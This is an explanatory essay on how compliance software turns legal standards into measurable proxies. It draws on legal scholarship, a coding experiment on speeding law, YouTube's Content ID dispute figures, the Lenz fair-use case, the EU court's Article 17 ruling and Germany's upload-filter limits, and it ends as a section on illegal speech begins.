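# When compliance software replaces the legal standard it was built to apply

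## From legal standard to software check

Many laws set what lawyers call standards, requirements that take judgement to apply in each case. American copyright law permits "fair" use of other people's work, banking rules call for customer checks in proportion to the risk, and disability law requires equal access. An organisation that handles thousands or millions of cases a year usually applies its legal standards with a compliance tool, which is software for meeting a legal duty or showing that the organisation has met it. Because software needs something to measure, the tool checks a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the law requires. A copyright filter, for example, checks whether an upload matches a file in a database, but a match doesn't settle whether the use was fair. Rules for advanced AI raise the same problem, because a duty to keep a model's risks acceptable has to be turned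 into tests that somebody can run.

A software check can differ widely from the law it is meant to apply. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes how Colorado's software for handling welfare claims asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars". The word appeared in no legal text and in none of the state's administrative materials. Even an honest answer would not establish whether the law entitled the applicant to food assistance.

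Most proxies are more sensible than that one, and there is a good argument for using them.

### Rules, standards and the case for proxies

A rule is a legal requirement fixed in advance, which an official can apply without weighing circumstances. "Do not drive above 55 miles per hour" is a rule. "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. The driver has to guess what speed a court would find unreasonable on a wet road at night, and the court decides afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) built a theory on this difference in timing, in which a law is a rule if lawmakers give it content before people act and a standard if it gets its content only after they have acted.

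The timing determines who has to find things out, and how many times. To set a good speed limit, a legislature studies roads, braking distances and accidents once. If it enacts a standard it can skip the study, but then every driver, lawyer and judge does a piece of that work again in every case. Suppose that the rule costs an amount F more to write than the standard, and that each case costs s less to settle under the rule, because people need less advice and hearings are shorter. Over n cases the rule comes out cheaper when

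n × s > F.

If, to use invented figures, the research costs an extra $1 million and the rule saves $200 a case, the rule pays for itself after 5,000 cases. A kind of dispute that comes up twice in a decade will never reach that number, so lawmakers do better to leave it to a standard. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out beforehand how it applies to their plans.

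The best defence of proxies, and a strong one, is that fixing a rule's content in advance is worthwhile when the same kind of case keeps recurring, as it does for a video platform, a bank or a large employer. Without a tool, most of these cases would go to a hurried clerk with a checklist or get no check at all, rather than to a thoughtful judge with time to consider them. A proxy is also predictable, since anyone who knows the test can find out where they stand before they act. It treats like cases alike in one sense, because the same input gives the same output, whoever the applicant is and whatever the clerk's mood. Some scholars would confine automation to areas of law where officials have little leeway. Escher and colleagues trace this view to the legal scholar Harry Surden. Under his "variable determinacy thesis", personal income tax is a good candidate for code because different officials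 would reach much the same result.

The usual complaint against rules is that they catch the wrong cases. A speed limit catches the safe driver on an empty road and misses the dangerous one who stays just under the limit in fog. For a compliance tool, flagging a lawful or harmless case is a false positive, and missing an unlawful or harmful one is a false negative. Kaplow argues that much of this trouble comes from rules being simple, and that a law's simplicity is a separate matter from when its content is decided. A legislature could write a very detailed rule, with different speed limits for rain, darkness and traffic. Software can apply detailed rules easily, so on this argument a good tool could make fewer mistakes than human officials applying short rules they have to remember.

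But Kaplow was comparing ways for lawmakers to make law, and a software vendor is not a lawmaker. He also counted everyone's costs, whereas a company that buys a tool counts only its own licence fees, staff time and risk of a fine. If the people wrongly flagged bear the cost of those errors, the tool can be cheap for the company even when its total cost to everyone is high, and the company's accounts would not show that.

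### Programmers as interpreters

In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger examined who writes the content when financial firms use software to manage risk. Regulators had moved away from detailed rules and told firms to identify and manage their own risks, expecting each firm to exercise judgement about its own business. Large firms could only do this with automated systems. According to Caroline Bradley's Jotwell review of the article, *Better (or Worse?) Risk Management Through Technology* (2009), Bamberger thought that programmers who build such a system have to choose how to interpret the law and how to express that interpretation in code. Because a computer can't run a principle such as "manage your credit risk prudently", they replace it with thresholds and formulas, and the firm ends up applying a rule even though the regulator deliberately chose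 a principle.

Bamberger describes several groups of experts who understand one another imperfectly, and each can alter the law's meaning. Managers adapt the law as they apply it, and the programs then change it again, perhaps in ways the managers do not fully understand. On this account, a risk-management system itself becomes a source of risk.

Bamberger's other objection would stand even if the programmers got everything right. A regulator turns a broad principle into a specific rule through a public process, and people who dislike the result can object. But the choices inside a compliance tool come from what he calls "private third-parties invisible to regulators", and nobody outside the vendor may know that a choice was made.

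*From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi (2022)* makes the general point that regulation by code is always more specific and less flexible than the legal provisions behind it, which lets developers build in their own reading. Even a machine-learning system applies a rule, though one that is much harder to read than a speed limit. A system that has learned from thousands of past decisions can take in many circumstances at once and return a probability, which seems closer to weighing a case. But as Hildebrandt points out in *Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past*, somebody has fixed in advance, in the code, the probability at which the system acts. If the threshold is 0.80, a case that scores 0.79 goes through and a case that scores 0.81 does not.

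### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how much interpretation programmers do when they turn a law into code. They chose speeding law, which seems to leave nothing to interpret. Speeding is usually a strict liability offence, meaning that drivers are liable whatever they knew or intended (Practical Ethics, *Strict-ish liability?*), so a program need only compare a driver's speed with the limit.

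The researchers took the speed data for an hour-long commute from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius and paired it with speed limits they had compiled by hand. Fifty-two programmers, working independently, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. They were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and they had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group was told to implement "the letter of the law". Another was told to implement its intent, which a programmer could take to mean tolerating minor infractions. The third group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed for accuracy, and also received a spoken briefing on it.

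Everyone worked with the same limits and the same drive data, but the number of tickets ranged from none at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The spread arose partly because the programmers had to decide whether a long stretch above the limit was one offence or a separate offence at each reading, which traffic law had never needed to settle. A police officer with a speed gun takes only occasional readings, but a car's computer takes them continuously. At one reading per second (a rate chosen here for the arithmetic), ten minutes of speeding is either one ticket or 600. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin. Ars Technica noted that most American officers let drivers exceed the limit by 5 to 10 miles per hour, and students who had coded the letter of the law found their programs issuing far more tickets than an officer would. Terrain mattered too,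 because on hills the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly at it.

Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one said no, and the one who agreed did so on the condition that she could build in a backdoor exception for herself.

The result weakens the defence of proxies on the point of equal treatment. A single program will ticket every driver on the same terms, but the same commute brought no penalty or a ruinous one depending on which student had written the code. The researchers traced the bias to the drafting, when one person's assumptions are written into code that then applies them consistently. They thought the variation would stay wide unless a legislature or an enforcement agency took precautions, such as writing the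 specification itself and testing the software rigorously.

In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argued that sloppy drafting is only part of the problem, because legislatures wrote many laws on the unspoken assumption that officials would enforce them with some leniency. A program that enforces the written limit every time therefore makes the law stricter in practice, even though the statute has not changed. Red-light cameras still involve discretion, because they often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and someone had to choose that figure.

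Students with no legal training and nothing at stake are poor stand-ins for a professional vendor, and adding a lawyer to the team might solve the problem. Escher and colleagues tested this by giving fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code, with both clear-cut and open-ended elements, and asking them to build a tool that would tell laypeople how the law applied to the circumstances they entered. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, five working alone and four in pairs. The other six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of screen captures, conversation and messages.

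Including a law student did not help much. Teams with and without one mostly produced software that gave incorrect legal advice, and the tools tended to overstate how strict the law is. The computer scientists and the law students interpreted the text by different methods and had no good way of reconciling them. The participants did not recognise the errors in their software, and the computer scientists in particular were confident that their tools would be useful. The participants were again students on a short deadline, but Escher and colleagues reply that much real legal software is built under similar conditions, with little time and by developers trained in only one of the two fields. The tendency to overstate the law's strictness is perhaps the most important finding, because errors that tend to disadvantage the people being assessed need a different correction from random ones.

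Judging by a recent study of a law that is nearly all arithmetic, experienced developers would face the same problem. *One Vote, Several Parliaments (2026)* applies every admissible reading of Italy's electoral law, which sets out how votes become seats, to the complete data from the 2022 general election. The readings do not all elect the same people, and the study traces each affected seat to a named person. The differences come from the law's text, not from programming errors. The text leaves parts of the counting procedure open, so whoever writes the code has to choose how to fill them in. A word like "reasonable" leaves far more room for interpretation than a vote count does.

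### How an organisation's response becomes the law

A bad translation of a legal standard does not change the law as long as courts are willing to say it is bad. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how courts stop doing so in US employment discrimination cases. She called the process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes from inside the field it is supposed to govern.

The process begins with ambiguous law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate, but in general terms, and says little about what they must do to comply. Employers still want evidence that they comply. Human resources professionals and lawyers, who make their living by explaining legal risk, tell them to create anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures for harassment complaints. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, calls these symbolic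 structures. They are easy to see and resemble law; a grievance procedure, for example, looks a little like a court. Employers copy them from one another until any responsible company is expected to have them.

Managers run the structures according to their own concerns, so a complaint about discrimination may end up being treated as a personality clash to smooth over. Edelman calls this managerialization. When an employee sues, the employer's lawyers point to the grievance procedure, which judges have by then seen in many other cases. Judges at first merely mention such procedures, later treat them as relevant to whether the employer discriminated, and eventually defer to them as evidence of compliance, often without looking into whether they worked. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims that depends partly on their having taken reasonable care to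 prevent and correct harassment. Employers usually show such care by pointing to a grievance procedure, so a procedure they devised in response to the law became part of the test for obeying it.

Edelman's evidence includes surveys and interviews, an analysis of human resources journals, the guidelines of the federal agency that enforces Title VII, and a large body of trial and appeal court decisions. The argument requires only that courts credit the structures without checking whether they work, so it holds even if some of them are useful. *Political Economy and Working Law (2019)*, an essay on the book, says that managerialization is not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law (2019)* leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to further research. A grievance procedure can get people their jobs back, but a judge has to ask about a particular procedure's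 results to know whether it does.

Edelman wrote about policies and offices, so the theory has to be extended to cover software. *Let's Talk (2019)* has already extended it to financial regulation, picking out three factors from Edelman's account that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, the lack of a clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries between the law and the people who must follow it. The vendor of a compliance tool is one such intermediary. The tool also seems to supply the missing measure, because it produces many scores, logs and pass rates. But those figures record what the tool did, not whether customers got fair treatment or disabled visitors could use the website. A court that accepts the figures as evidence of those outcomes does what Edelman's judges did with the grievance procedure. "Drift" here means the whole process by which people come to treat a tool's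 check as the legal requirement itself.

A proxy can also become less accurate without any court ruling. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually put it more bluntly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Before anyone enforces a proxy, it may track the legal standard quite well, because nobody has a reason to satisfy one without the other. Once a fine or a contract depends on it, organisations look for the easiest way to pass, which often leaves the underlying conduct unchanged. Drivers who brake for a speed camera and accelerate past it, for example, pass the check but still speed on the rest of the road. So a tool's accuracy when it is adopted is a weak guide to its accuracy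 three years later, and the more weight a regulator puts on the score, the less anyone can rely on the old validation study.

### Three claims and five questions

Critics of compliance software often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that the tool makes errors. Every method of applying a law does, human judges included, so an error rate means little until one knows what the alternative would have got wrong and whether the mistakes tend to be too strict or too lenient. A different claim is that the organisation treats the tool's output as final, closing the account or sending out the demand without review by anyone who has the power to reverse the result. This depends on staffing and procedure, so it can be true of even a very accurate tool. The most serious claim is that courts or regulators accept the output as the law, so that passing the check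 counts as compliance or failing it counts as a breach. Only this last kind of acceptance changes the law itself, because a result that a court would once have corrected, for someone with enough time and money to challenge it, no longer counts as an error.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far the first two can go without official acceptance by a court. The welfare agency's system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and inferred a debt wherever the average did not match what the person had reported. Entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so anyone with irregular work could appear to owe money. The agency pursued these sums as debts, and Escher and colleagues cite the scheme as an example of legal software that charged citizens with false debts. When a test case reached Australia's Federal Court in 2019,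 the government conceded and the court declared the debt invalid. The scheme did enormous harm, but it did not change the law on what welfare recipients owe.

A government agency can accept a program's reading of the law without any court ruling on it. According to Robohub, Surden remarked at the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the speeding experiment that the tax-preparation program TurboTax embodies many judgements about tax law, which the US Internal Revenue Service accepts more or less without question. If the agency never challenges a reading, that reading is in practice the tax code for millions of taxpayers. A single audit or lawsuit could still upset it, so the lack of a challenge is weaker evidence than a ruling that the law has changed. Legislatures can also adopt a proxy openly, for instance through a safe harbour, a provision that protects from liability anyone who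 follows stated steps. That does change the law, but elected representatives have made the change in public and can reverse it.

To tell these situations apart in a given field, one has to ask the same things each time:

- What does the law require? The answer has to come from the statute and the cases, since a vendor's description of the law may already contain the proxy.
- What does the tool check? This means the actual measurement, such as a match, a score above a threshold or a ratio between two groups.
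- Who bears the errors? False positives and false negatives often land on different people, and the organisation that chose the tool may bear neither.
- Who accepted the tool's answer? An employee who clicks "approve", a regulator who never asks and an appeal court that rules on the point are very different cases.
- What corrected it, if anything did? It might have been an appeal, a lawsuit, an audit, a new statute or a newspaper story, and it matters whether the correction reached only the person who complained or also changed the tool.

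## Copyright filters and fair use

American copyright law lets people use protected work without permission when the use is fair, and Congress left courts to work out what is fair case by case. The Copyright Act gives examples, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and lists four factors for a court to consider:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
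- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole;
- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

Courts weigh the four fair use factors together, and the Copyright Act sets no numerical threshold for any of them. Using ten seconds of a song may be fair in a review but unfair in an advertisement.

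European Union law lists specific exceptions instead of applying a general fairness test. For uploads to sharing platforms, every member state must allow quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. These categories are narrower than fair use but still take judgement to apply. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deckmyn* (2014) that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and be humorous or mocking. Pastiche, roughly the open imitation or reworking of older material, is harder to define.

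The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) gives American platforms a safe harbour from liability for what their users upload if, among other things, they promptly remove material after a copyright owner sends a valid notice. The Act does not require YouTube to scan uploads, but YouTube has done so since 2007 with a tool called Content ID, which now accounts for more than 99% of the copyright actions on the site.

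### From reference file to counter-notice

Most copyright owners have no access to Content ID. YouTube reserves it for those with exclusive rights to a large body of material that users often upload, which in practice means companies such as record labels, film studios and broadcasters. In 2025, 7,626 rightsholders had access and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

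The copyright owner first supplies a reference file, a copy of the song, film or programme. According to YouTube's *What is a reference?*, the site turns this file into a digital fingerprint and compares it with other people's uploads. An audio fingerprint describes a particular recording, while a melody fingerprint describes the tune, so a singer's cover can match a song even though it contains none of the original recording. The two need separate treatment because a label often owns the recording while a publisher controls the composition. YouTube scans each video on upload, but a claim can also arrive long afterwards, when an owner adds a new reference file or YouTube changes its matching algorithm.

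The owner also chooses in advance what will happen to matching videos. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, the software can block the video, run advertisements on it for the owner's benefit, or leave it alone and report its viewing figures, and the choice can differ by country. Owners picked advertising for over 90% of claims in 2025. But YouTube blocks any vertical video of one to three minutes that has an active claim, whatever the owner chose.

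An uploader who gets a copyright claim can accept it, cut or mute the matching part, replace the music, or in some cases share the revenue. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*, reports that creators outside the European Economic Area can now replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental. All of these options resolve the claim without anyone considering whether the original use was lawful.

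Contesting the claim takes up to four steps, which YouTube sets out in its copyright transparency report for the second half of 2023:

1. The uploader disputes the claim. The claimant has 30 days to release it or reinstate it, and if no answer comes, the claim lapses.
2. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant now has seven days and must release the claim, let it lapse, or send a formal takedown request under the DMCA or a similar law. An uploader whose video is blocked may be able to skip the first step and start here.
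3. A valid takedown request removes the video and puts a "copyright strike" on the uploader's account. Three strikes within 90 days cost the uploader the account and every video on it.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notice, a legal demand to restore the video. The claimant then has ten business days to show that it has gone to court. Otherwise YouTube puts the video back.

A claimant who uses all the time allowed can make the dispute last more than seven weeks, a long delay for a video about current news. At the first two steps, the claimant decides whether its own claim was right. YouTube says it does not mediate copyright disputes and cannot settle questions of ownership or licensing. It does check that counter-notices are complete and clearly explained, and in the second half of 2023 it forwarded only 21% of them. One of its examples of a rejected counter-notice came from someone who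 had credited the copyright owner, which does not amount to having permission.

### What a match proves

A match is good evidence that an upload contains something very similar to the reference file. But comparing fingerprints doesn't show whether the claimant owns the material, whether the uploader has a licence for it, or whether an exception covers the use, and infringement depends on all three.

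Copyright filters can misidentify owners when somebody submits a reference file containing material that is not exclusively theirs. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up with claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA. Similarly, a talk show that submits a whole episode containing a film clip can end up claiming the filmmaker's official upload of the film. Formal takedown requests, which do not need a fingerprint match, can rest on the same mistake. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) reports that a music company had Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, taken down and later withdrew its claim.

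Copyright filters can flag licensed uses because the fingerprint database doesn't record every licence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out in a white paper on Content ID that a creator who has paid to use a song can still receive a claim for using it.

The length of a match is some evidence on the third fair use factor, the amount taken, but it is poor evidence of how important that part was and no evidence of the use's purpose or its effect on sales. EFF's best example is a video of a panel that New York University's law school posted in January 2020. Two music experts from opposite sides of the "Blurred Lines" lawsuit played parts of the songs to explain how they analyse similarity, and Content ID flagged the video. The school's copyright specialists were certain that it did not infringe, but they could not work out whether the school would lose its whole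 channel if it disputed the claims unsuccessfully. YouTube did not answer when they asked, and the claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

Most creators don't have a law school's backing, and the ones EFF interviewed had learned to edit their videos to pass the filter. Reviewers pick the shortest clip that will pass instead of the one that best illustrates their point, and they re-edit old videos when new claims arrive. One creator with over a million subscribers told EFF that all that matters is "are you smarter than a robot". EFF is a campaigning organisation and built its paper around three established creators, so the paper is better evidence of how the filter changes creators' editing than of how many creators it affects. Pirates also edit videos to get past the filter. YouTube says they mirror the picture, put a frame round it, change its colours or shift the pitch of the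 sound. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since critics shorten lawful quotations and pirates disguise unlawful copies to avoid the same match.

### 8.7 million reversals

According to YouTube figures reported by TorrentFreak, Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%), and 67.42% of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8,657,000

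So claimants gave up nearly 8.7 million claims in a year, about 0.35% of the total. (Rounding the three figures before multiplying gives about 8.5 million.) The tool's actual error rate could be much higher or lower than 0.35%.

YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer within 30 days, and it reports one combined figure for both outcomes. That figure may overstate the share of disputed claims that were invalid, because some of the abandoned claims were probably valid. A record label with millions of claims may let a valid one lapse because the video earns pennies.

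The much larger uncertainty is about uploaders who never disputed the claims against them. Suppose all 8.7 million reversals corrected real mistakes. If uploaders had successfully disputed half of all wrong claims, there would have been about 17 million wrong claims, or 0.7% of all claims. If they had successfully disputed one in twenty, there would have been 173 million, or 7%. At one in a hundred, there would have been 866 million, more than a third of all claims. The published data are not enough to determine which estimate is closest, because nobody knows how often uploaders dispute wrong claims.

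There are good reasons to think that many uploaders with a fair use defense don't dispute claims. A dispute draws the owner's attention to the video, and YouTube warns uploaders that the owner can respond with a takedown request and a strike. If a video earns little, accepting the claim gives up almost no money, while disputing it puts the account at some risk. In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and in 94% of those cases the uploader went no further. Uploaders who took a claim to appeal won 54% of the time, and in 2025 those who appealed after a rejection won 75% of the time, even though the claimant still made the decision. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so those rates would not hold for everyone who gave up, but they make it hard to believe that the first rejections were mostly sound.

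YouTube defends the tool by comparing dispute rates. Uploaders disputed 0.97% of the claims that rightsholders made by hand in late 2023 and only 0.42% of the automated ones. The comparison is weak evidence because the two kinds of claim cover different videos. Rightsholders make manual claims on what the software missed, including fleeting uses, where one would expect more arguments about fair use.

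Measuring a filter's accuracy properly requires uploading videos whose correct treatment is known in advance. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand videos, uploaded in private mode, and reported the results in *Out of Tune?*, the abstract of a 2025 study. They found that Content ID had an over-enforcement rate of 45% (flagging videos it should have left alone) and an under-enforcement rate of 45% (missing videos it should have flagged). It also failed to account for regional differences in copyright protection.

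Those rates are far higher than YouTube's half a per cent, but they measure something different. The researchers assembled the audit's sample, and ordinary uploads may be a very different mix. If 45% is the share of unprotected uploads that drew a claim, then the share of claims that are wrong depends on how common such uploads are. Among 1,000 uploads, half with protected material and half without, the tool would flag 275 of the first group and 225 of the second, so 45% of its claims would be wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 were unprotected, it would flag 495 protected videos and 45 unprotected ones, and about 8% of its claims would be wrong. The audit still refutes the idea that a low dispute rate means few mistakes.

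Bechtold and colleagues describe YouTube's matching technology as advanced and blame the problems on how it is used and who can use it. Copyright trolls, people who claim material they have no right to claim, drove the over-enforcement. Major labels used the system more effectively than independent ones and got better protection from it, an imbalance the researchers attribute mainly to YouTube's rules on who gets access. If they are right, more accurate matching would leave much of the problem in place, because the software often correctly matches a video to a faulty reference file.

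YouTube has a process for correcting faulty reference files. A team uses software and manual review to look for suspect files and asks their owners to explain or fix them. If an owner doesn't respond, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that came from it. This can free thousands of videos, including those of people who never complained, while a successful dispute frees only one.

### The rightsholders' case

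The realistic alternatives to Content ID are a much larger bureaucracy or much less enforcement, although critics tend to compare it with a judge. The tool made about 79 claims a second in 2025. Reviewing each one for just one minute would have taken some 23,000 full-time reviewers (at 1,800 hours a year), and one minute is not enough to weigh the four fair use factors.

Before Content ID, owners relied on the DMCA alone, which requires a label to search the site itself and send a notice for each infringing upload. By the time it finds one, the audience may have moved on. Even with Content ID, many infringing uploads get through. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads, many of them studio films posted between July 2024 and May 2025, that together drew more than 250 million views. Over 200,000 people watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*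 on YouTube soon after its release. For a studio in that position, the expensive errors are the infringing uploads that the filter misses, and the audit's 45% under-enforcement rate supports its complaint.

The strongest point in Content ID's favour may be that a claim usually leaves the video up and sends advertising revenue to the rightsholder, whereas a formal takedown removes it. Rightsholders had received over $12 billion this way by December 2024. A teenager who sets a holiday film to a hit song has probably infringed copyright, but everyone is better off if the film stays online with an advertisement. For the enormous number of uploads that are unlicensed copies, Content ID provides a cheap form of licensing that courts could never have supplied.

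When a label sets YouTube's matching tool to claim advertising money automatically, it collects that money even from a critic or teacher whose use was lawful and who owed it nothing, unless somebody objects. The owner therefore profits from false positives, at least for a while, and has little reason to look for them. YouTube's threat to withdraw access from owners who misuse the tool gives them some reason to avoid false claims. But a claim against ordinary fair use doesn't look like misuse, because the owner does own the song and the match is accurate.

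### Lenz and the deleted paragraph

American courts have come closest to ruling on this kind of software in a case that began with a manual search. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights in his songs, had assigned an assistant in its legal department to search YouTube every day. He recognised the song at once and put the video on a list of more than 200 for YouTube to take down. Lenz's first counter-notice failed on a formality. She sent a second with a lawyer's help, got the video back in mid-July, and then sued Universal for misrepresentation.

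The sender of a takedown notice must state a good-faith belief that the law does not authorise the use. In its amended opinion in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the law authorises fair use, so a copyright owner must consider it before sending a notice. Universal had instead given an assistant a proxy to apply. He checked whether the song was recognisable and whether it was the focus of the video, and he spared clips that had a second or less of a Prince song or in which the song was lost in the noise of a bar. None of the guidelines mentioned fair use. Judge Milan Smith, dissenting in part, wrote that Universal had checked for "significant use" and that its method did not consider the video's purpose, its non-commercial character or its effect on the market.

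Smith would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. The other two judges thought a jury should decide whether Universal's review had been enough to form a good-faith belief about fair use. They also held that the belief need only be sincere, so a court will not overrule an owner who has really considered the question, even if the judges would have reached the opposite answer. EFF, whose lawyers represented Lenz, objects that this rewards ignorance, since an owner who has never learned the four factors can't be caught misapplying them. The majority did say that an owner who only claims to have considered fair use is still liable, but proving what an owner sincerely believed about one video in a list of 200 is difficult and expensive.

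The court's opinion, as first published in September 2015, included a passage that would have mattered a great deal for automated enforcement. WilmerHale's note to clients, *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016), quotes the passage, which said that consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive" and that the use of algorithms "appears to be a valid and good faith middle ground" for handling a large volume of content. The judges had in mind a fairly strict program that would pick out videos whose picture and sound both matched the same work and which consisted almost entirely of that work. People would review the remaining videos.

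In March 2016 the court issued an amended opinion that omitted the passage, which ran nearly two pages, and the accompanying order gave no reason. The deletion removed the court's endorsement of automated review but did not prohibit it, so the appeals court has left open whether a program can "consider" fair use at all. Content ID would have had trouble meeting the deleted test anyway. EFF cites anecdotal evidence that it matches less than ten seconds of material, and a video with ten seconds of borrowed music is far from a complete copy. The parties settled in 2018, and no court ever decided whether the kitchen video was fair use.

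Automated notices have multiplied since then. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed over five billion removal requests in 2025, many of them for pages that were not in its index. Probably no one considered the four fair use factors for each request.

The *Lenz* duty also applies only to formal takedown notices. A Content ID claim is a step in YouTube's private system, so an owner can block a video or collect its revenue without declaring any belief about fair use. The owner has to make that declaration only if the uploader disputes the claim, loses, and appeals, and the owner then sends a takedown notice instead of releasing the claim. Of the billion or so claims from the second half of 2023, 13,486 ended in a removal after a failed appeal, or about one in 75,000. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.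 That is less than one lawsuit for every 23 million claims made that year. No American court has accepted a Content ID match as proof of infringement, but for nearly every uploader the match decides the outcome.

### The Court of Justice on upload filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms directly liable for infringing uploads. A platform can escape liability by making its "best efforts" to get licences, to keep out works that owners have identified, and to remove works on notice and stop them from coming back. Before most of the national laws requiring filters had taken effect, Poland asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul the duties to keep out identified works and to stop removed works from coming back. It argued that these duties violate freedom of expression.

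In *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Poland's challenge to Article 17 of the copyright directive. The court agreed with Poland that platforms receiving enough uploads have to use automatic filters to comply, and that filtering before publication restricts expression. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17 survives, but freedom of expression safeguards are key*, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to these filters at the hearing. The court still found the restriction justified because the directive limits what filters may do. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, and so could block lawful uploads, would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

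The directive requires platforms only to make best efforts to keep infringing works out, but it requires national law to actually secure users' freedom to quote, criticise and parody. Quintais (2022), in *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights*, infers from this difference that the users' exceptions rank above the filtering duty when the two conflict. France, Spain and Portugal had argued at the hearing that a good complaints procedure would protect users well enough, even if the filter blocked too much at first. Quintais reads the court as rejecting that argument and leaving complaints to deal only with mistakes that remain after the law has limited the filter itself. In support, Quintais cites YouTube's own statistics for the first half of 2021, when uploaders disputed about 0.5% of more than 700 million claims. Quintais treats the low rate as evidence that wronged users seldom complain,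 while YouTube cites the same kind of figure as evidence that its system works.

The ruling is demanding, and existing filters may not be able to satisfy it. In talks organised by the European Commission, the major platforms admitted that their tools can't assess context, which parody and quotation depend on. The court also held that platforms need not block material if they would have to make an independent legal assessment to find it unlawful. Quintais concludes from this that a platform may filter in advance only what is obviously infringing, such as a complete copy of a film. Everything less clear should go online first, and a person can examine it if the owner objects. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in 2015 but later deleted it from its opinion.

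The court did not say which uploads count as obvious or how many mistakes are acceptable. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had wanted a low rate of false positives and a presumption that ambiguous uploads are lawful, but he did not specify a rate. National legislatures had to translate "adequately" into rules a platform could implement, but many just copied Article 17 into their own law.

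### Germany's fifteen seconds

Germany's copyright platform law, in force since August 2021, sets numerical limits on the small extracts it treats as "presumably authorised" uses: 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text, and 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic. The upload must combine the extract with other content and, except for images, contain less than half of the original work. The use must also be non-commercial or earn only insignificant sums. If an upload meets these conditions, the platform must leave it online until any complaint about it is resolved.

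Germany's numerical limits, such as fifteen seconds of music, are a proxy for quotation or parody, just as a Content ID match is a proxy for infringement. Some people will post fourteen-second clips that neither quote nor parody anything. But the limits create a rebuttable presumption in the user's favour, meaning that the law treats a clip as lawful unless someone proves otherwise. When the proxy is wrong, an unlawful clip usually stays up for a while. This harms the copyright owner, though the owner is partly compensated by a right to payment from the platform for these small uses.

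An extract is not unlawful just because it exceeds the fixed limit, for example by running to 16 seconds. The user can mark a longer quotation or parody as legally permitted, and if the other conditions are met, the same presumption protects it. The fixed limits therefore settle most small cases with little effort, which fits Kaplow's theory of rules. Users with unusual cases can still rely on the general exceptions. This design depends on users marking uploads honestly, and the law lets platforms exclude people who repeatedly mark them falsely.

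The statute also provides for cases where a few seconds are the most valuable part of a work, such as the winning goal of a football match. A rightsholder with a record of reliability can have the upload blocked immediately, while the complaint is pending, by declaring that the presumption is wrong and that the clip seriously damages the work's commercial value. A person must examine the upload before the rightsholder makes this declaration.

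## Illegal speech and removal deadlines

In Germany it is a crime to display a swastika as propaganda but legal to show one in a history lesson, a news report or a work of art. A court therefore has to look at how the person used the symbol. Whether speech counts as incitement or a threat also depends on context, including who the audience was and whether the speaker meant it. Satire can use almost the same words as the speech it mocks.

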